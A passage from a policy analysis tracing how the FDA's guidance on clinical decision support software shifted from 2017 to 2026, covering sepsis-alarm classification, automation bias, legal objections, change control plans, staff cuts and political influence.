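The final guidance, issued in September 2022, dropped the framework and its lenient treatment of low-risk software. The FDA said it had relied on comments on the second draft. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* concluded that the guidance significantly narrowed the exemption. Software now failed the recommendation criterion if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options, or if it supported an urgent decision. A risk score for a particular disease counted as a specific diagnosis. The FDA's examples of devices included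 software that detects sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm. Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis, Stroke* describes the regulatory status of such predictive tools as previously unclear.

The FDA justified both conditions by citing automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much. It argued that a clinician is more likely to accept a single answer than to question it, and that someone in a hurry has no time to look at other information.

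The current version of the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software dates from January 2026. According to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript from the consultancy Innolitics, software that gives a single specific answer still fails the recommendation criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. A sepsis alarm is still a device, although the condition about urgent decisions moved to the independent-review criterion, as Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained to industry that March in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*.

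The table shows how each version applies to the alarm and to a less urgent product that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis in the 90 days after a planned operation. The FDA named sepsis alarms only in 2022 and 2026, so the other entries are based on its general tests and closest examples.

| Version | Alarm that explains its reasoning | Alarm with undisclosed reasoning | 90-day risk score that explains its reasoning |
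|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 draft | Probably exempt, if it uses public sources | Device | Probably exempt, if it uses public sources |
| 2019 draft | Probably a device | Device | Probably exempt |
| September 2022 | Device | Device | Device |
| January 2026 | Device | Device | Device, but probably not enforced |

The 2026 entry for the risk score is based on the FDA's example of software that estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days after a lung transplant. The agency does not intend to enforce the rules against that program, but it does intend to regulate one that uses near real-time measurements to predict death during surgery or a hospital stay. A program that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings fails the images-and-signals criterion, because the FDA treats repeated measurements as a "pattern". It usually does not treat occasional readings from routine checks as one.

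### What the FDA gained and lost by using guidance

Guidance let the FDA give far more detail than a statute could. The 2026 text has 32 examples of software that remains a device and more than 30 of software that can be exempt. Some examples come in pairs that differ in one respect, and a developer can learn more from such a pair than from the words "independently review". For example, the FDA will not enforce the rules against a program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will if the program predicts trouble in the next 24 hours.

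Guidance was slow at first. The FDA took almost six years after the Cures Act to publish a final version. That was longer than the four-year average for the binding rules in GAO's sample, even though the FDA did not have to follow the procedure for such rules.

The 2026 revision was easier because the FDA did not ask for comments first. It used its "Level 2" procedure, which is for guidance that describes existing practice or makes minor changes. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this choice unusual because the changes were more than minor. The FDA reissued the text 23 days later to delete a leftover reference to urgent decisions. An FDA file with the new date still contains the stricter 2022 wording on risk scores and urgent decisions, which contradicts what Faruq and Deoras told industry in March.

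The 2022 version exposed a weakness in how the FDA makes guidance. Companies had commented on a draft built around the international risk framework, and the final text replaced that framework with conditions they had not seen. An agency writing a binding rule generally has to ask for comments again if the public could not have foreseen the final version from the proposal.

Even after *Loper Bright*, few companies would ignore the guidance and risk going to court, because hospitals are wary of buying software that the FDA considers an illegal device. The revision was easy for the FDA, but a company that followed the 2022 text and paid to get a risk score cleared may now compete with companies that skipped the process.

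### The case against the 2022 text

In February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the 2022 guidance. The main legal objection, which King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* also makes, is that the FDA added conditions to the recommendation criterion that are not in the statute. Congress exempted software that provides "recommendations". A message that a patient probably has sepsis and may need antibiotics is a recommendation in ordinary English, even if it is urgent and offers no alternatives.

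Others had already made this argument. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Overhauls its Draft Guidance on Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software* (2019) questioned how the FDA could conclude that all software that drives care went beyond what Congress meant. FAH (2020), a hospital association, reminded the FDA that Congress had wanted to prevent over-regulation of this technology.

The clause that lets the FDA bring exempt software back under regulation strengthens the objection. Congress foresaw that some exempt software would prove dangerous, and it required the FDA to make a finding, give public notice and take comments before regulating it. If the agency can reach the same result by reading "recommendation" narrowly, the clause has little effect.

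The FDA has a good case for its position on urgent decisions but a weaker one for its position on single answers. A nurse with minutes to act cannot meaningfully review a program's reasoning, so an urgent alarm plausibly fails the independent-review criterion as Congress wrote it. In 2026 the FDA moved its condition on urgency to that criterion, which made the condition easier to defend in court. The case on single answers is weaker because a clinician with enough time can check the basis for one suggestion as easily as for five. The FDA has kept its interpretation on single answers but mostly stopped enforcing it, so a later commissioner could resume enforcement without changing the interpretation.

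### Approving changes in advance

Disputes over the definition matter less when device regulation is less burdensome. The burden is unusually high for AI software because developers retrain it often, and a significant change to a device can require a new FDA review. According to TechTarget, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 on how it might review such software.

In December 2022, three months after the stricter guidance, Congress passed a law that lets a maker include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without another application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asked makers of AI devices to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

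For a sepsis alarm, it might work like this:

1. The maker applies for clearance and proposes to retrain the program every year on new hospital records.
2. The plan specifies a test set that the developers may not use for training, and the minimum results. For example, the new version must detect at least 80 percent of sepsis cases and raise no more false alarms than the old one.
3. The FDA reviews the program and the plan together.
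4. A year later, the maker retrains the program. If it passes the test, hospitals get the update without a new review. If it fails, they keep the old version.
5. If the maker wants to use the alarm for children, which the plan does not cover, it has to apply again.

Under a plan like this, the FDA and the maker decide when a change to one product is large enough to matter, using tests that suit that product. The EU's one-third rule for modified AI models handles this question badly. The plan does not change which software is a device.

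The method requires an agency that can judge whether a test set is fair and whether 80 percent is good enough. New York City's consumer department, which first proposed a bias calculation that ignored the spread of scores, would struggle to approve such plans. The method also doesn't help companies that have software near the boundary and want to avoid the first review.

### Staff, fees and the 2025 cuts

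The FDA set up a Digital Health Center of Excellence in its device centre in September 2020, and still directs developers' questions there in its guidance. The two officials who explained the 2026 revision came from separate divisions for digital health policy and technology assessment. Fulmer and Paulsen presented the 2022 version. One was the Center of Excellence's acting deputy director, and the other was a division director in the office that reviews cardiovascular devices. By contrast, every contact named in the FTC's notices on children's privacy was an attorney. The FDA also has long experience with the products, and had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices by early 2025.

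Companies pay for part of this expertise. In September 2022 Congress renewed the fees that device makers pay the FDA, which should raise about $1.8 billion over five years. The fees let the agency hire more reviewers than taxpayers alone would fund, but the agency has to negotiate the programme with industry every five years, and the current one ends in September 2027. New York's frontier AI office will depend on a few companies in a similar way.

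In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed recently hired staff across the FDA, including medical device reviewers, and within days the agency asked some of them to return. In March the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 jobs, nearly a fifth of its workforce. The department promised to spare device reviewers but did not mention the staff who write policy. It is unclear how many of those who left worked on digital health.

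Nine months later the FDA narrowed its oversight of decision-support software. Nothing shows that having fewer staff motivated the change, though it does give an agency a reason to review fewer products. The errors in the revised guidance could be signs of a small or hurried staff. Besides the leftover reference to urgent decisions, the 29 January version still refers developers to a policy on clinical evaluation of software that the FDA withdrew on 7 January, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

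### Did expertise produce a stable line?

All four versions classify some software the same way. Software that plans radiation treatment from scans or diagnoses sleep apnoea from breathing patterns is a device, while software that uses approved drug labels to warn of a drug allergy is exempt. These cases depend mostly on the kind of data a program uses, which the statute addresses directly and engineers can check.

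The cases where the FDA's classification has changed depend on what counts as a recommendation. In 2017 and 2019 the FDA exempted software that suggested a suitable chemotherapy drug from a patient's records. In 2022 it classified software that named one specific drug from a diagnosis and a biopsy result as a device. In 2026 it exempted a program that uses the same information to identify patients who fit a drug's approved use. Software that looks for possible opioid addiction was a device in 2019 if it did not explain its inputs, and a device in 2022 whether or not it explained them. The FDA's 2026 list of examples does not include this software.

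Over nine years, the FDA repeatedly changed its mind about how far to trust doctors to question a computer, though medicine did not change that much. Knowledge of software does not settle this, but psychology might help. On automation bias, the stricter 2022 guidance cites a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision systems. Experiments comparing clinicians who see one suggestion with clinicians who see a ranked list would have been better evidence for the line the FDA drew that year.

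That line was also easy to get around. A program that named one drug was a device, but one that listed the same drug first and two others below it could be exempt. A hurried doctor might well choose that drug in either case. New York City's hiring rule has the same flaw. The FDA's 2026 policy reduces the incentive to pad a list, but the developer now makes the initial decision about whether only one option is "clinically appropriate".

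It is harder to judge whether any version put the line in the safest place. That would require comparing how patients fared with reviewed and unreviewed software, including patients who missed out on a useful program because its maker could not afford a review. The motor definition from 1992 shows that a stable line isn't necessarily accurate.

### Learning, politics and industry pressure

The FDA sometimes learned from comments. When it published the second draft, its principal deputy commissioner, Amy Abernethy, told critics "We heard you", according to MobiHealthNews' *FDA releases revised draft guidance*. That draft dropped the demand for public sources. The 2026 text also has improvements that seem to come from experience. It advises developers to put the most important information first so that clinicians are not overwhelmed, and its paired examples answer questions that companies would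 ask. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental, and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that the FDA wanted to "adapt to the times".

But the FDA cited no new evidence about single answers. In the 2022 text, it warned that automation bias may be more likely when software gives one answer instead of a list. The 2026 text keeps the definition of automation bias and the warning about urgent decisions, but omits that sentence without explanation.

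The evidence for a political explanation is more direct. Commissioner Marty Makary said in a video that the January 2026 changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) ties them to the administration's emphasis on deregulation. The FDA relaxed its guidance on wellness products the same day. The chairman of the Senate's health committee had also criticised the 2022 guidance, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

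Industry had been pushing in the same direction for years. McCarty (2026), in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*, writes that the 2022 version "set a dismal record for pushback". Other groups wanted stricter rules. NCHR, a health research group, had asked the FDA to make developers disclose detailed information about their algorithms, not just a list of inputs. In the 2026 version, the FDA moved slightly the other way, asking for a summary of the general approach at a level of detail that suits the user.

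Industry did not get everything it wanted, since software that issues urgent alarms or advises patients directly still counts as a device. The FDA had also tightened its policy in 2022 despite industry's comments, which an agency under industry's control would be unlikely to do. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the record does not prove capture, because nobody has shown that the stricter policy served patients better.

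Politics best explains the timing, since the industry made the same complaints in 2023 and 2026 and the main change was the administration. The complaints explain much of the content, because the FDA relaxed the two conditions that critics had accused it of inventing. Expertise probably shaped the details, including the decision to keep urgent alarms under review. A public comment period would have made these influences easier to tell apart, since the FDA would have had to publish its proposal and hear from critics on both sides before acting.
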